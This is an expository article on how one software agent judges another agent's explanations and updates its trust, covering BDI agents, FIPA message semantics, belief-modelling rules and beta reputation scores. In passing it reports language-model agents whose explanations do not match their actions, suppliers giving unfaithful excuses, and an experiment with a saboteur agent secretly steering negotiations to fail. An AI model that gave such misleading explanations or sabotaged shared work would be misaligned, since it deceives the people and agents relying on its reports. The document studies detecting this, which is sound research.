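# How an Artificial Agent Interprets Another Agent's Explanations and Updates Its Trust

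## What a receiving agent must decide when another agent explains itself

An inter-agent explanation is an explanation that one artificial agent gives to another, rather than to a human. An agent here is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as the software that drives a car or a large language model with the authority to place orders. When one agent (the explainer) gives reasons for something it has done, believes or recommends, the other (the receiver) must decide how much to believe those reasons and what to do about them.

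### Two cars and a pedestrian

Beaumont, Yan and Collier's October 2025 workshop paper, *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, describes an example with two self-driving cars. Car A detects a pedestrian on a crossing and brakes. Car B has not detected the pedestrian and cannot interpret the braking, so it requests an explanation from Car A.

Both cars are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that keep explicit records of what they currently take to be true (beliefs), what they aim to bring about (desires, or goals), and which plans they have committed to (intentions). *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes the intention in such an agent as the product of the current belief and desire. These terms don't imply that the agent is conscious. A belief is an entry in a data store, so a BDI agent can explain itself fairly easily by looking up the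 entries.

Car A's log has six entries. It perceived a pedestrian, added the belief that a pedestrian is at the crossing, created the goal of slowing down, selected a plan for that goal, formed an intention to carry out the plan, and started to brake. In its request, Car B names the action "brake" in a vocabulary both cars share. It also gives its programming language, which differs from Car A's, and its general type, which is the same. Car A can therefore leave out details specific to its own language and answer in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. Working backwards from the action, it explains that it braked because it intended to slow down, intended to slow down because that was its goal, and had that goal because it believed a pedestrian was at the crossing.

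What Car B does with this answer takes up much less of the paper. Car B could check whether the reason matches any plan of its own. With luck it has a plan to brake for pedestrians, and it brakes too. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can ask for more detail. (None of this has run on a machine yet. A prototype that demonstrates the example is on the paper's list of future work.)

Car B can check against its own plans that a pedestrian would be a good reason to brake, but this doesn't establish that a pedestrian is there. Car B also has to judge the explanation itself, which can be complete, well formed and sincere but still wrong, for example if Car A's camera mistook a shadow for a person. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case from mobile networks. After an outage, many devices try to reconnect at once, and their setup messages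 clog the control channels, leaving the channels for user data nearly empty. A monitoring agent that has never met this pattern takes the low data traffic as a sign that nobody needs the cell. It recommends switching off capacity and cites the traffic figure, which is correct, as its reason. An energy-saving agent follows the recommendation and turns temporary congestion into another outage.

Car B must also compare the explanation with what it has observed. If it sees no pedestrian because a parked van blocks its view of the crossing, then Car A knows something that Car B doesn't. If Car B has a clear view and the crossing looks empty, that counts against Car A. Chergui and colleagues argue more generally that a receiver has reason to trust a disagreeing peer more if the peer has valid data that the receiver lacks, and less if it has misread evidence that both of them have. Disagreement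 alone doesn't show which is the case, so the receiver has to work out what the other agent was in a position to see.

Then Car B has to revise its model of Car A. Car A may have better sensors, or it may brake at shadows, and knowing which will matter the next time Car A brakes. Last, Car B has to act or ask again. A car may well have to do this first, and it can act on an explanation it doesn't much believe, since braking for nothing wastes a few seconds and ignoring a real pedestrian may kill someone.

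Chergui and colleagues give their network agents a similar sequence of four steps to complete before acting. The receiver updates its profile of the sender based on the new message, estimates from that profile what the sender actually believes, calculates how much weight that belief deserves, and combines it with its own view accordingly.

### Theory of mind and trust

Theory of mind, a term from the study of people, is the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. It is especially useful when the other agent's beliefs are mistaken. For example, if Car A has recorded a shadow as a pedestrian, Car B must represent that mistaken belief to expect Car A to brake. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, adds that a machine with this capacity should be able to explain why others behave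 as they do, which a program that merely extrapolates a car's path from past paths cannot do.

Trust is the receiver's readiness to rely on another agent for a given matter, based on what the receiver expects of that agent's competence and willingness. Car B may sensibly rely on Car A about pedestrians but not about ice. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) treats trust as a prediction, based on earlier dealings, that another agent will deliver a good outcome. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as a private threshold that depends on the context, and distinguishes it from reputation, which is an agent's public and verifiable history. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold that someone sets for a dangerous job. In both usages, trust belongs to the receiver, so an explainer cannot simply send it along with the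 message.

### Why agents should explain themselves to each other at all

*Not just for humans*, a 2020 discussion paper by Omicini, proposes explanation as a basic tool of communication between agents. It isn't obvious that programs need explanations from one another, since they have had standard message formats for exchanging data for decades.

His argument starts with people, who reach many of their conclusions by intuition. Intuition is hard to share, so they try to construct a rational account that others can follow. Artificial intelligence has a similar split. Deep learning systems produce results whose origin is hard to trace, while logic-based systems derive theirs by explicit steps. A system that supports legal decisions might combine both kinds, with some agents that learned from databases of past cases and others that reason from a formal version of the law. A common message format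 lets these agents exchange statements, but it doesn't show them how the others arrived at those statements. They need to know this to draft a joint, well-reasoned proposal before anything goes to a human decision maker.

Omicini adds that in open systems, which agents of any make may join, agents are generally opaque to each other. He considers it impractical to assume in such systems, as older theories of agent communication did, that a sender says only what it believes. He also thinks trust and reputation are poor substitutes for that assumption, because they are hardly effective where membership keeps changing and don't scale up easily. He argues that if agents shared their reasoning as well as their conclusions, they could understand each other about as deeply as an open system permits.

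An agent that would send a false statement can also send a false explanation, so explanations have the same sincerity problem they were meant to relieve. Omicini partly concedes this when he remarks in a parenthesis that people may "make up" the rational account of their intuitions. An account composed to share a result need not describe what produced it. An explanation is faithful when the reasons it states are the ones that produced the action. A receiver can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since an unfaithful one may read just as well.

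Omicini uses "explanation" only for the explainer's act of turning one representation of a thing into another, much as a mathematics teacher turns an equation into a drawn curve. The act neither requires nor guarantees that anyone understands. Interpreting the explanation is a separate activity, which the receiving agent carries out.

The gap he pointed to remains in the protocols that language-model agents now use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looks at two widely known ones, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents find each other, exchange messages and manage tasks. It concludes that such protocols "address communication, but not trust".

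### What the existing designs specify

BDI agents are the natural place to look for an answer because their beliefs and goals can be read directly. *Engineering Inter-agent Explainability in BDI Agents* (Beaumont, Yan and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on explanation in such agents and finds that most of it is aimed at humans. According to the slides presenting the survey, the reviewed systems give explanations as narratives, as dialogue or through a user interface, and they take requests through a user interface or as "why" and "why not" questions, but a user interface is of little use to another agent.

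Their roadmap for explanations between agents has five parts. Agents need a protocol for requesting and exchanging explanations. They need to collect material for explanations while they run, partly automatically and partly under the programmer's control. The elements of an agent's running state and the relations among them need identifiers, so that the agent can record which goal led to which action. The agent must then retrieve the relevant material and assemble an explanation from it. Finally, the explanation should have a uniform format that another machine can process. A simple prototype covers the middle three parts, according to Beaumont and colleagues in the two-car paper. It lacks the protocol and the uniform format, which are the two parts another agent would use directly.

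Nearly all of this is work for the explainer. The receiver asks at the start and gets a message at the end, and the roadmap has no separate part for deciding whether to believe the message. The two-car paper mentions "explanation interpretation algorithms", but their only use there is for Car B's check against its own plans. The slides list trust and reputation among the applications, where an agent might explain its behaviour or the rating it has given to someone else. Building the explainer first is sensible, since there is nothing to judge until an agent can produce an explanation, but it leaves the receiver's design much less developed than the explainer's.

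### A late delivery

The two cars are an easy case in one respect, because Car A may be wrong but has no reason to mislead. In commerce, an agent may have such a reason, as an invented example shows.

A buyer agent orders parts from a supplier agent. The supplier has filled ten earlier orders, nine of them on time. The eleventh, for 100 parts, arrives four days late. The buyer asks why, and the supplier answers, "The port was closed." The buyer has to decide whether to place its next order with the same supplier. Before reading the answer, it assigns the probabilities in the table to three possible causes of the delay.

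| Cause | Probability | What happened | What to expect of the next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 50% | The goods were ready and the closed port held them up | On time, once the port is open |
| Careless | 30% | The supplier booked the transport too late | Quite possibly late again |
| Diverted | 20% | The supplier sent the first batch to another buyer | On time, unless another buyer wants the goods |

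The supplier's answer fits the first row, but it is evidence for that row only to the extent that a blocked supplier is more likely to give it than a careless or diverting one. If the supplier would have blamed the port whatever the cause, the buyer should stay at 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

The port may really have closed in all three cases. A supplier that sent the goods elsewhere on Monday can truthfully report that the port closed on Tuesday, and a notice from the harbour authority will confirm it. The statement is true, but the explanation is unfaithful because the closure didn't cause the delay.

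### Four views and four questions

Researchers have proposed four broad ways for a receiver like the buyer to proceed. It can treat the explanation as a report of mental states, and learn from "the port was closed" what the supplier believed and why it acted as it did. It can rely on the supplier's record, giving more weight to nine out of ten orders on time, and now one more late, than to anything the supplier says about the port. It can infer which goals and motives would make sense of both the delay and the explanation. Or it can accept only what it can check. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) supports this last approach for language-model agents because, without verification, the reasoning they attach to their actions may degenerate into persuasive "cheap talk", meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and that a dishonest sender can send as easily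 as an honest one.

A good deal of the disagreement among these views comes down to four questions of fact:

- Do agents' explanations match their beliefs and actions? Wang (2026), in *TriEx*, reports systematic mismatches among language-model agents in strategic games, which is awkward for anyone who would read an explanation as a plain report.
- Does a receiver that models the other agent's mind make better decisions than one that doesn't bother?
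- When a receiver has worked out that an adviser is biased or incompetent, does it act on that, or follow the advice anyway?
- Can follow-up questions bring out anything that the first explanation left hidden, or does a supplier with one good story simply have a second one ready?

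## An explanation as a report of beliefs, goals and intentions

The most direct way for a receiver to use an explanation is to believe it and record it. If the supplier reports what it believed, wanted and planned, and the buyer uses those terms in the same way, the buyer can copy the report into its model of the supplier and use the model to predict what the supplier will do. Car B does roughly this with Car A's account of its braking.

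By reporting its goals, a supplier can tell a buyer in one message what it would do if another customer offered more money. Ten past deliveries show how often the supplier is punctual, but they may not show this, because such an offer may never have come up. The same terms also apply to different kinds of program. FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which published one of the two best-known languages for messages between agents, points out that a goal can be an explicit entry in a BDI agent or implicit in the code of a simple Java program. The buyer therefore doesn't need to know how the supplier works internally. There is still an argument for explicit mental terms now that language models exist. Lorini, in *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, argues that machine learning alone won't give a conversational agent sophisticated social intelligence, and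 that such an agent also needs formal languages for theory of mind and explanation.

### What an "inform" message conveys

FIPA's standard treats a message as an action, much as a judge marries a couple by declaring them married. According to lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), Cohen and Perrault in 1979 defined such actions in the format that planning programs use for physical ones, listing what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. A speaker can't generally force a hearer into the mental state it wants, so the changes listed for speech are only the ones the speaker hopes for.

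Under the standard, an agent may "inform" another of a statement on three conditions. It must hold the statement to be true, it must intend the receiver to come to believe it, and it must not already think that the receiver has a view on the matter. For a sender i, a receiver j and a statement φ, the formula for the sender's beliefs is

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

where B stands for belief, Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way or the other without being sure. The intended effect is Bⱼφ, that j believes φ.

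From the statement, the receiver may infer that these conditions hold, and so that the sender believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver may also conclude that the statement is true depends on "the receiver's trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender".

A receiver can infer that a sender believes what it says only if senders follow the rule against informing others of things they don't believe. A footnote in the standard excludes cases where an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information. The underlying logic also assumes that agents are always right about their own mental states, so an agent intends something exactly when it believes that it intends it. An agent that fits this model can therefore lie about its intentions but can't misreport them by mistake.

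The standard treats reasons in less detail than statements. Of its 22 message types, the closest to an excuse is "failure", which reports that the sender tried to do something and didn't manage it, and attaches a reason. The formula joins the parts with "and": I intended to do it, it was feasible, I tried, it isn't done, and the port was closed. FIPA acknowledges that the last part is supposed to be the cause and that the formula doesn't express this. A diverting supplier could therefore truthfully put the port closure in that slot, even if the closure wasn't the cause. The sender may also fill the slot with the constant "true", which gives no information about the reason.

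The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes working software that implements this semantics. The software extends JADE, a leading platform for FIPA agents, and checks whether the messages an agent sends and receives make sense under the standard. For example, it blocks an "inform" whose content is an action instead of a proposition. Such a check can't detect whether the sender believes a proposition it sends.

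### How the receiver updates its model

Much of the earlier work on agents that model other agents took the model as given. Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018), in *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication*, give BDI agents rules for building one out of the messages they exchange. Their message types come from KQML, the other well-known agent language, whose "tell" does the job of "inform". Suppose the buyer asks whether the port was closed, and the supplier tells it that the port was closed. The rules then work as follows:

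1. On sending the question, the buyer records that the supplier now believes that the buyer wants to know about the port.
2. On receiving the question, the supplier records that the buyer wants to know.
3. Before replying, the supplier estimates from its existing model of the buyer whether the buyer will believe the answer. It then records that the buyer believes the port was closed, with a label for how certain this is.
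4. On receiving the reply, the buyer estimates whether the supplier really believes it. It then makes two entries. One is that the port was closed, tagged with the supplier as the source. The other is that the supplier believes the port was closed, again with a label for certainty.

Each entry is also an event that can trigger a plan, so the buyer's programmer could add a rule that looks for other shipments through the same port. The buyer has put the supplier's statement among its own beliefs, so without the tag it couldn't later tell hearsay from observation.

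Panisson and colleagues also prove that agents with these models reach a shared belief after one message, while agents without them need at least two, because each has to tell the other. The proof assumes that the agents cooperate, trust each other and never lose a message, so it does not address whether an agent should believe the explanation.

A later version by the same group fills in the labels. A sender sets its label to the reliability of the channel, and a receiver sets its label to its trust that the sender is telling the truth. The agent keeps every labelled entry and calculates its confidence in the attribution as

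confidence = average label + λ × number of entries, up to a maximum of 1

where λ is a small bonus for repetition. In the group's example, Alice trusts Bob at 0.8 and λ is 0.1. One message from Bob gives her a confidence of 0.9 that he believes what he told her, and a second, identical message makes her certain.

The bonus follows an idea from the theory of common knowledge, that people who keep telling each other the same thing grow surer of what the other believes. This is harmless when students like Alice and Bob swap definitions for a seminar. But a supplier that blamed the port twice would also make the buyer certain that the supplier believed it, and a liar can easily repeat itself. The group allows for other formulas, and a buyer would need one that gives very little weight to repeats from the same source. Reports from different sources would help more. *Distributed Theory of Mind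 in Multi-Agent Systems*, by da Silva, Rocha and colleagues, describes agents that share their models of other agents' minds, so that an attribution can draw on several lines of evidence.

An agent can use these attributions directly in its decisions. In another of the group's examples, a professor agent has to decide which of several students to offer a paper to write. For each student, it multiplies its confidence that the student likes writing papers by its confidence that the student knows each of the two subjects. Ted scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and Alice scores 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504, so Ted gets the offer. A slightly different label for either of them could have reversed this. The professor also draws conclusions from questions, so when Alice asks whether a seminar is coming up, it records with confidence 0.7 that she would like to give it. The rule for "ask" supports only the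 conclusion that she wants to know the answer. The professor is guessing that she asked because she wants to give the seminar.

### When a reason explains anything to the receiver

The buyer must also see how the reason bears on its question, and that depends on what it already believes. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, illustrate this with three housemates and a wet floor. Mary knows that it rained overnight and that the roof has a hole. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain. Tom came home in the rain but was away when the others found the hole. To work out why the floor is wet, each man needs the fact he is missing, so Mary tells Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole.

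In their definition, α explains β for agent i if, after i has revised its beliefs to take in α, it believes β and its beliefs are consistent:

[α]ᵢ(Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)

Here [α]ᵢ stands for the revision and ⊥ for a contradiction. A common older definition required an explanation to be consistent with the receiver's prior beliefs. Revision removes that requirement, so a buyer that had assumed the port was open can give up the assumption and still receive an explanation. Shvo and colleagues also define a weaker kind of explanation, after which the receiver merely stops believing that β is false.

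The definition does not require α to be true. If Mary told Bob that Tom had poured water all over the floor, Bob would have an explanation even if Tom had not. Shvo and colleagues treat honesty as a separate property and call an explanation "subjectively truthful" if the explainer believes it.

The definition also works poorly when the receiver already knows the fact being explained, as the buyer does. If the supplier replied that seven is a prime number, the buyer's beliefs would remain consistent and still include the late delivery, so the reply would count as an explanation. The formal version of the housemates' story avoids this problem because Mary takes Bob and Tom to believe that the floor is dry. The buyer can avoid it by setting aside its knowledge of the delay and asking whether a closed port would have led it to expect one.

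Most of this account concerns how an explainer should choose what to say, but Shvo and colleagues note that a receiver could make up for a poor choice by reasoning about the explainer's beliefs. If Mary confuses Bob with Tom and tells Bob about the hole, Bob might infer that she thinks he knows it rained. Similarly, "the port was closed" explains the delay only to a buyer that knows the parts travel through that port. By not mentioning the route, the supplier indicates that it thinks the buyer already knows it.

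Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, set a stricter test, which determines whether the receiver understands an explanation. They represent the explanation as a tree that runs from starting assumptions through intermediate steps to a claim. The receiver attaches to each statement a term that records its own justification for that statement, and inserts a variable as a placeholder where it has no justification. The receiver understands the explanation if and only if the term for the final claim contains no placeholders, which means that the receiver can justify every assumption and every step.

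The supplier might explain that the port was closed, so the ship couldn't unload, so the parts arrived late. The buyer can justify both steps from what it knows about shipping. But it has only the supplier's word for the closure itself, and the logic has no rule that turns someone's word into a justification. In this technical sense the buyer doesn't understand the explanation, although it knows what the words mean. It can keep the argument with a placeholder where the justification for the closure should be. If a later explanation derives the closure from things the buyer can already justify, that derivation replaces the placeholder and completes the argument.

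Luo and colleagues use this as the basis for a conversation between an explainer and a receiver. The receiver answers each statement in the tree with 1 if it can follow the explanation to that point and 0 if it can't, and the explainer uses these answers to choose its next explanation. In their example, a chatbot tells a sick user to drink water because illness causes fluid loss. The user accepts that he is sick but can't see why this leads to fluid loss, so the chatbot says instead that illness makes people thirsty. Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation ends with the user able to justify the claim, provided the explainer is aware of an explanation he would understand.

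The proof assumes that feedback is truthful, and in this logic every justified belief is true. These assumptions suit a patient chatbot better than a supplier with a reason to deceive. Luo and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the listener accepts an explanation. Their example is a policeman who doesn't accept a party as a reason for speeding.

### What the buyer now believes

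If the buyer follows these rules, "the port was closed" gives it the following entries.

| Subject | Entry in the buyer's model | What the entry depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The port | It was closed | The supplier is sincere and well informed |
| The supplier's beliefs | It believes the port was closed | The supplier is sincere |
| The supplier's view of the buyer | It didn't think the buyer already had a view about the port | The supplier keeps to the rules for "inform" |
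| The supplier's aim in replying | It wants the buyer to believe the port was closed | The supplier chose to send the message |
| The supplier's plan | It meant to ship on time, and the closure stopped it | The buyer reads the reply as the cause of the delay |

The buyer needs the entry about the plan to decide on the next order, because everything else in the table could be true of a blocked, a careless or a diverting supplier. If the buyer accepts that entry as a sincere report, it can rule out the careless and diverting suppliers, and the probability that the supplier was blocked rises from 50 to 100 per cent. No rule for "inform" or "tell" supports such a large increase on the basis of four words.

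### The objection that nobody can check

Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge both objected in the late 1990s that an outsider can't verify an agent's mental states. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, argue that one agent can't determine another's beliefs or intentions without unrealistic assumptions, such as a single designer controlling both agents, which would remove the independence they were supposed to have. They trace the mistake to the approach's origins in tools that help a human user and expert systems built by a single party, where it was natural to assume cooperation. KQML's design went further by assuming that agents are both sincere and credulous.

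The problem is especially awkward for a standard. FIPA requires any agent that implements "inform" to implement it as defined, so a supplier that informs the buyer of something it doesn't believe violates the standard. But the evidence of what the supplier believes is only in its own program. Chopra and Singh conclude that checking compliance is impossible on this approach. They dismiss FIPA's formal semantics as "nonsense" that nobody ever used, which is a little unfair because the JADE add-on did use it.

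This criticism seems right for a public standard, which is of little use if nobody can tell who keeps to it. It has less force against a model that the buyer keeps for its own use. People can't look up each other's intentions either, but they still predict one another by guessing at them. Chopra and Singh themselves allow that mental terms are a natural way to describe how an agent reasons internally. The objection does mean that the buyer can't treat reading the supplier's message as equivalent to reading the supplier's log.

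### Public commitments, or degrees of belief

Chopra and Singh instead define messages by the commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result. The supplier's offer might create C(supplier, buyer, order placed, parts delivered by the due date). When the buyer places the order, the commitment becomes unconditional. The supplier satisfies it by delivering the parts by the due date and violates it otherwise. Each side can check this from the messages and the arrival date, without knowing what the other was thinking. Designers can also add a commitment that applies if the first is violated, such as a discount on the next purchase.

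On this reading, the supplier broke its commitment when the due date passed, and the port closure makes no difference unless the contract has an exception for it. Even if the buyer also treats "the port was closed" as a commitment to the truth of that statement, a diverting supplier could keep that commitment as easily as a blocked one. The blocked, careless and diverting suppliers have all broken the delivery commitment in the same way. The buyer can use commitments to work out what the supplier owes it for the eleventh order, but they are much less help in deciding whether to place a twelfth.

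The other option is to keep the mental terms and give up certainty, as Panisson's group does with its labels. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the supplier names the real cause of a delay, and a 20 per cent chance that it would blame the port whatever had happened. A blocked supplier is then certain to give the answer that the buyer received, while a careless or diverting one gives it with probability 0.2. Multiplying these probabilities by the buyer's original estimates of 50, 30 and 20 per cent gives 0.50, 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale to about 83 per cent for a blocked supplier, 10 per cent for a careless one and 7 per cent for a diverting one. The buyer is now much more confident, though not certain, that the supplier was blocked, and it hasn't had to verify anyone's mental state.

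The calculation's weak point is that it uses the same figure, 80 per cent, for every cause, although a supplier that diverted the goods has more to hide than one that the port held up. (*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, uses the same kind of model for agents that deceive on purpose.) The figure also needs a source. Panisson's group sets it equal to the receiver's trust in the sender, and FIPA also leaves the matter to trust, but both take that trust as given. The receiver might be able to base it on the ten earlier orders, since the supplier's message can't establish it.

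## Trust as a record of past conduct

A receiver can also judge an explainer by counting what it has done, without inferring what it believed. The buyer can see when each order arrives and what is in the box, but not what the supplier believed when it booked the ship. The supplier may say whatever suits it about its beliefs, but it can build a good delivery record only by delivering. Counting works on any kind of supplier, because it doesn't depend on how the supplier is built. It also helps the buyer plan, because if three orders in ten go wrong, the buyer must prepare for that, however good the supplier's reasons were each time.

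*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) defines trust as one agent's estimate of the probability that another will fulfil its obligations. The only input to this estimate is a list of past outcomes, each recorded as 1 if the contract was fulfilled and 0 otherwise.

### From outcomes to a score

The usual way to turn such a list into a probability comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. Suppose the supplier has some fixed but unknown reliability p, the chance that any one order goes well. Before the first order, the buyer treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A supplier with reliability p produces a particular run of s successes and f failures with probability pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, so after seeing that run the buyer weights each value of p by this amount. The result is a beta distribution, and its average is

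expected reliability = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An unknown supplier therefore starts at 1/2.

Nine of the supplier's ten earlier orders came on time, but suppose that one of those nine contained the wrong parts. The buyer then has eight successes and two failures, which give 9/12, or 0.75. The late eleventh order lowers this to 9/13, about 0.69. The supplier's remark about the port has no place in the formula, so the score is 0.69 whether the port was closed or not. (Jøsang and Ismail do allow partial credit, so the buyer could enter a late but complete order as half a success and half a failure.)

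The same score can rest on a little evidence or a lot. Teacy and colleagues measure confidence as the probability that the true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the score. The table uses a margin of 0.1 on either side.

| Record | Successes | Failures | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown supplier | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 20% |
| The supplier before the eleventh order | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 58% |
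| The supplier after the eleventh order | 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 56% |
| A supplier with 98 orders | 74 | 24 | 0.75 | 98% |

Confidence grows with the number of orders, though not with every order. The late delivery was a mild surprise, so it left the buyer slightly less sure.

### A separate record for explanations

A supplier can be punctual without being honest about its failures, or the reverse, so the buyer needs a second record to judge "the port was closed". This record uses the same formula but counts explanations instead of deliveries. The buyer checked the supplier's explanations for the two earlier failures and one proved true, which gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a similar approach for language-model agents, in which a monitoring system scores every message for trustworthiness and uses those scores to build a running record of each sender.

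The second record shows how often the supplier names the real cause of a delay, which the buyer previously had to assume. Replacing the assumed 80 per cent with 50 lowers the probability of a blocked supplier from about 83 per cent to 67. The probability of a careless supplier is then 20 per cent, and that of a diverting one is 13. The explanation still raises the buyer's estimate that the supplier is blocked above the original 50 per cent, but by only half as much.

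Two checked explanations are very little evidence, and confidence in this score is only 30 per cent. The buyer should record a success only if the stated cause was the actual cause, which is much harder to check than whether the port was closed.

### Reports from other buyers

When the buyer's confidence is too low, it can ask other buyers for their counts and add them to its own. If the reports are honest and the supplier treats everyone alike, these counts are as useful as if the buyer had placed the orders itself. But other buyers may have reasons to misreport. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a finding that ratings on the auction site eBay were almost always positive, and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and took revenge.

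Jøsang and Ismail weaken each report according to the reporter's own reputation. Teacy and colleagues instead test the reporter's earlier reports against what happened next. Suppose another buyer reports 17 successes and one failure with the supplier, a score of 0.9. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands and find the band for this report, here 0.8 to 1.
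2. Collect the past deals in which the same reporter gave a score in that band and the buyer then saw the outcome for itself. Say there were ten, and eight went well.
3. Form a beta distribution from those ten outcomes and measure how much of it lies inside the band. Here it is 38 per cent, which is the estimated accuracy of the report.
4. Move the report's average and its spread towards those of a complete unknown, keeping only 38 per cent of the distance, and convert the result back into counts.

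The adjustment reduces the report's 17 successes and one failure to about 1.9 and 0.6. At face value, the report would have raised the supplier's score from 0.69 to 0.84, but the adjusted report raises it only to 0.71. Adjusting the spread as well as the average prevents a liar from gaining more influence by claiming thousands of orders.

Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 101 suppliers and 20 reporters, comparing their method with an extension of the beta system that discards opinions far from the average. When half the reporters lied, their method's errors fell as the buyer gained experience of the reporters. The rival method's errors stayed level because it doesn't use that experience to identify liars. When all 20 lied, both methods did worse than assuming 0.5 for every supplier, though Teacy and colleagues' method did less badly. Reporters can easily all be liars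 in practice, because if no honest buyer has dealt with a supplier, only those with a reason to lie will have an opinion of it.

### When the supplier changes

The model so far depends on reliability being fixed, an assumption that Teacy and colleagues admit is often unsafe. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Before adding a new outcome, the buyer multiplies its old counts by the factor, so each outcome loses weight as newer ones arrive. In one of their examples, an agent receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Its score ends at 0.50 without forgetting. A factor of 0.9 lowers the final score to 0.14, a much better forecast of the next deal.

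Forgetting limits how much evidence the record can hold. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight never exceeds ten orders' worth, so even a flawless supplier's trust score can't rise above 11/12, and confidence stops growing after a few dozen orders.

Language-model agents can keep records of this kind. In an experiment by Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, and one of them secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents counted public events for and against each counterpart, such as a confirmed compromise or an unexplained reversal, and a beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 did the rest. In the main setting, honest agents ranked the saboteur below everyone else in more than 89 per cent of assessments under every condition. When the models scored counterparts by their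 own criteria, the result depended heavily on the model: about 98 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 75 to 89 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. (Whether the agents then negotiated better is a separate matter.)

The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a stranger's. It stood out because the honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. A buyer with only one supplier would see a middling score and have no other supplier to compare it with.

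### One score for several causes

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue that reducing trust to a single probability leaves out information the truster needs. They are responding to the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to talk of calculated risk. They accept that he would be right if trust were only a probability. But an anxious father who wonders whether a boy is safe company for his daughter asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than for a probability, because he wants specific information to base his estimate of the risk on.

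In their theory, trust consists of several beliefs about the other agent. It is able to do the job (competence), it intends to do it (willingness), and it won't change its mind halfway (persistence). To these they add beliefs about circumstances, such as whether the port will be open. They calculate a degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of these beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

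where willingness is itself the product of intention and persistence. The multiplication assumes that the factors are independent, which is doubtful for a supplier that books late because it doesn't much care about the order. With invented strengths, the three possible causes of the delay can all give the buyer's 0.69.

| Supplier | Opportunity | Ability | Willingness | Product | What the buyer might do |
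|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 | Ask for a route through another port |
| Careless | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.69 | Order earlier and ask for proof of booking |
| Diverting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.69 | Add a penalty for selling the goods elsewhere |

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that different weaknesses call for different remedies. A penalty may deter a supplier from selling to a higher bidder, but if the supplier is willing and the problem is the port, switching ports is more likely to help. They add that two agents facing the same overall risk may reasonably decide differently, depending on whether the weakness lies in the partner or in the circumstances.

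This seems right about remedies, but the score is a better guide to whether to order again. If ports close at random, closures are part of the supplier's long-run failure rate, and the score should count them. The score is misleading when the cause of past failures has gone away. A supplier held up by a single strike is more likely to fulfil the twelfth order than its score of 0.69 indicates, and the buyer could learn this from an explanation, if it can believe it.

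### Separate records, and what they cost

A defender of counting can reply that the buyer can keep more than one record. Teacy and colleagues recommend treating different obligations separately, since an agent may be good at one service and poor at another. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes a profile for language-model agents with entries for completion rate, timeliness, resources contributed and consistency of submitted records.

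Splitting a record by aspect loses no data, because every order is evidence on each aspect. The buyer has nine punctual deliveries and two late ones, which give 10/13, or 0.77, for punctuality. If the eleventh order contained the right parts, the buyer has ten correct orders and one wrong one, which give 11/13, or 0.85, for accuracy. But these two scores don't distinguish a careless supplier from a disloyal one, since both deliver late.

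To tell them apart, the buyer has to split the record by circumstance. A diverting supplier should be late mainly when other customers want the same goods, while a careless one should be late at any time. Suppose four of the eleven orders fell in busy periods, and both late deliveries were among them. The punctuality score is then 3/6, or 0.50, for busy periods and 8/9, or 0.89, for quiet ones. This difference suggests diversion, but both late orders would fall in busy periods about once in nine times even if lateness had nothing to do with demand. A careless supplier may also slip more often when it is busy.

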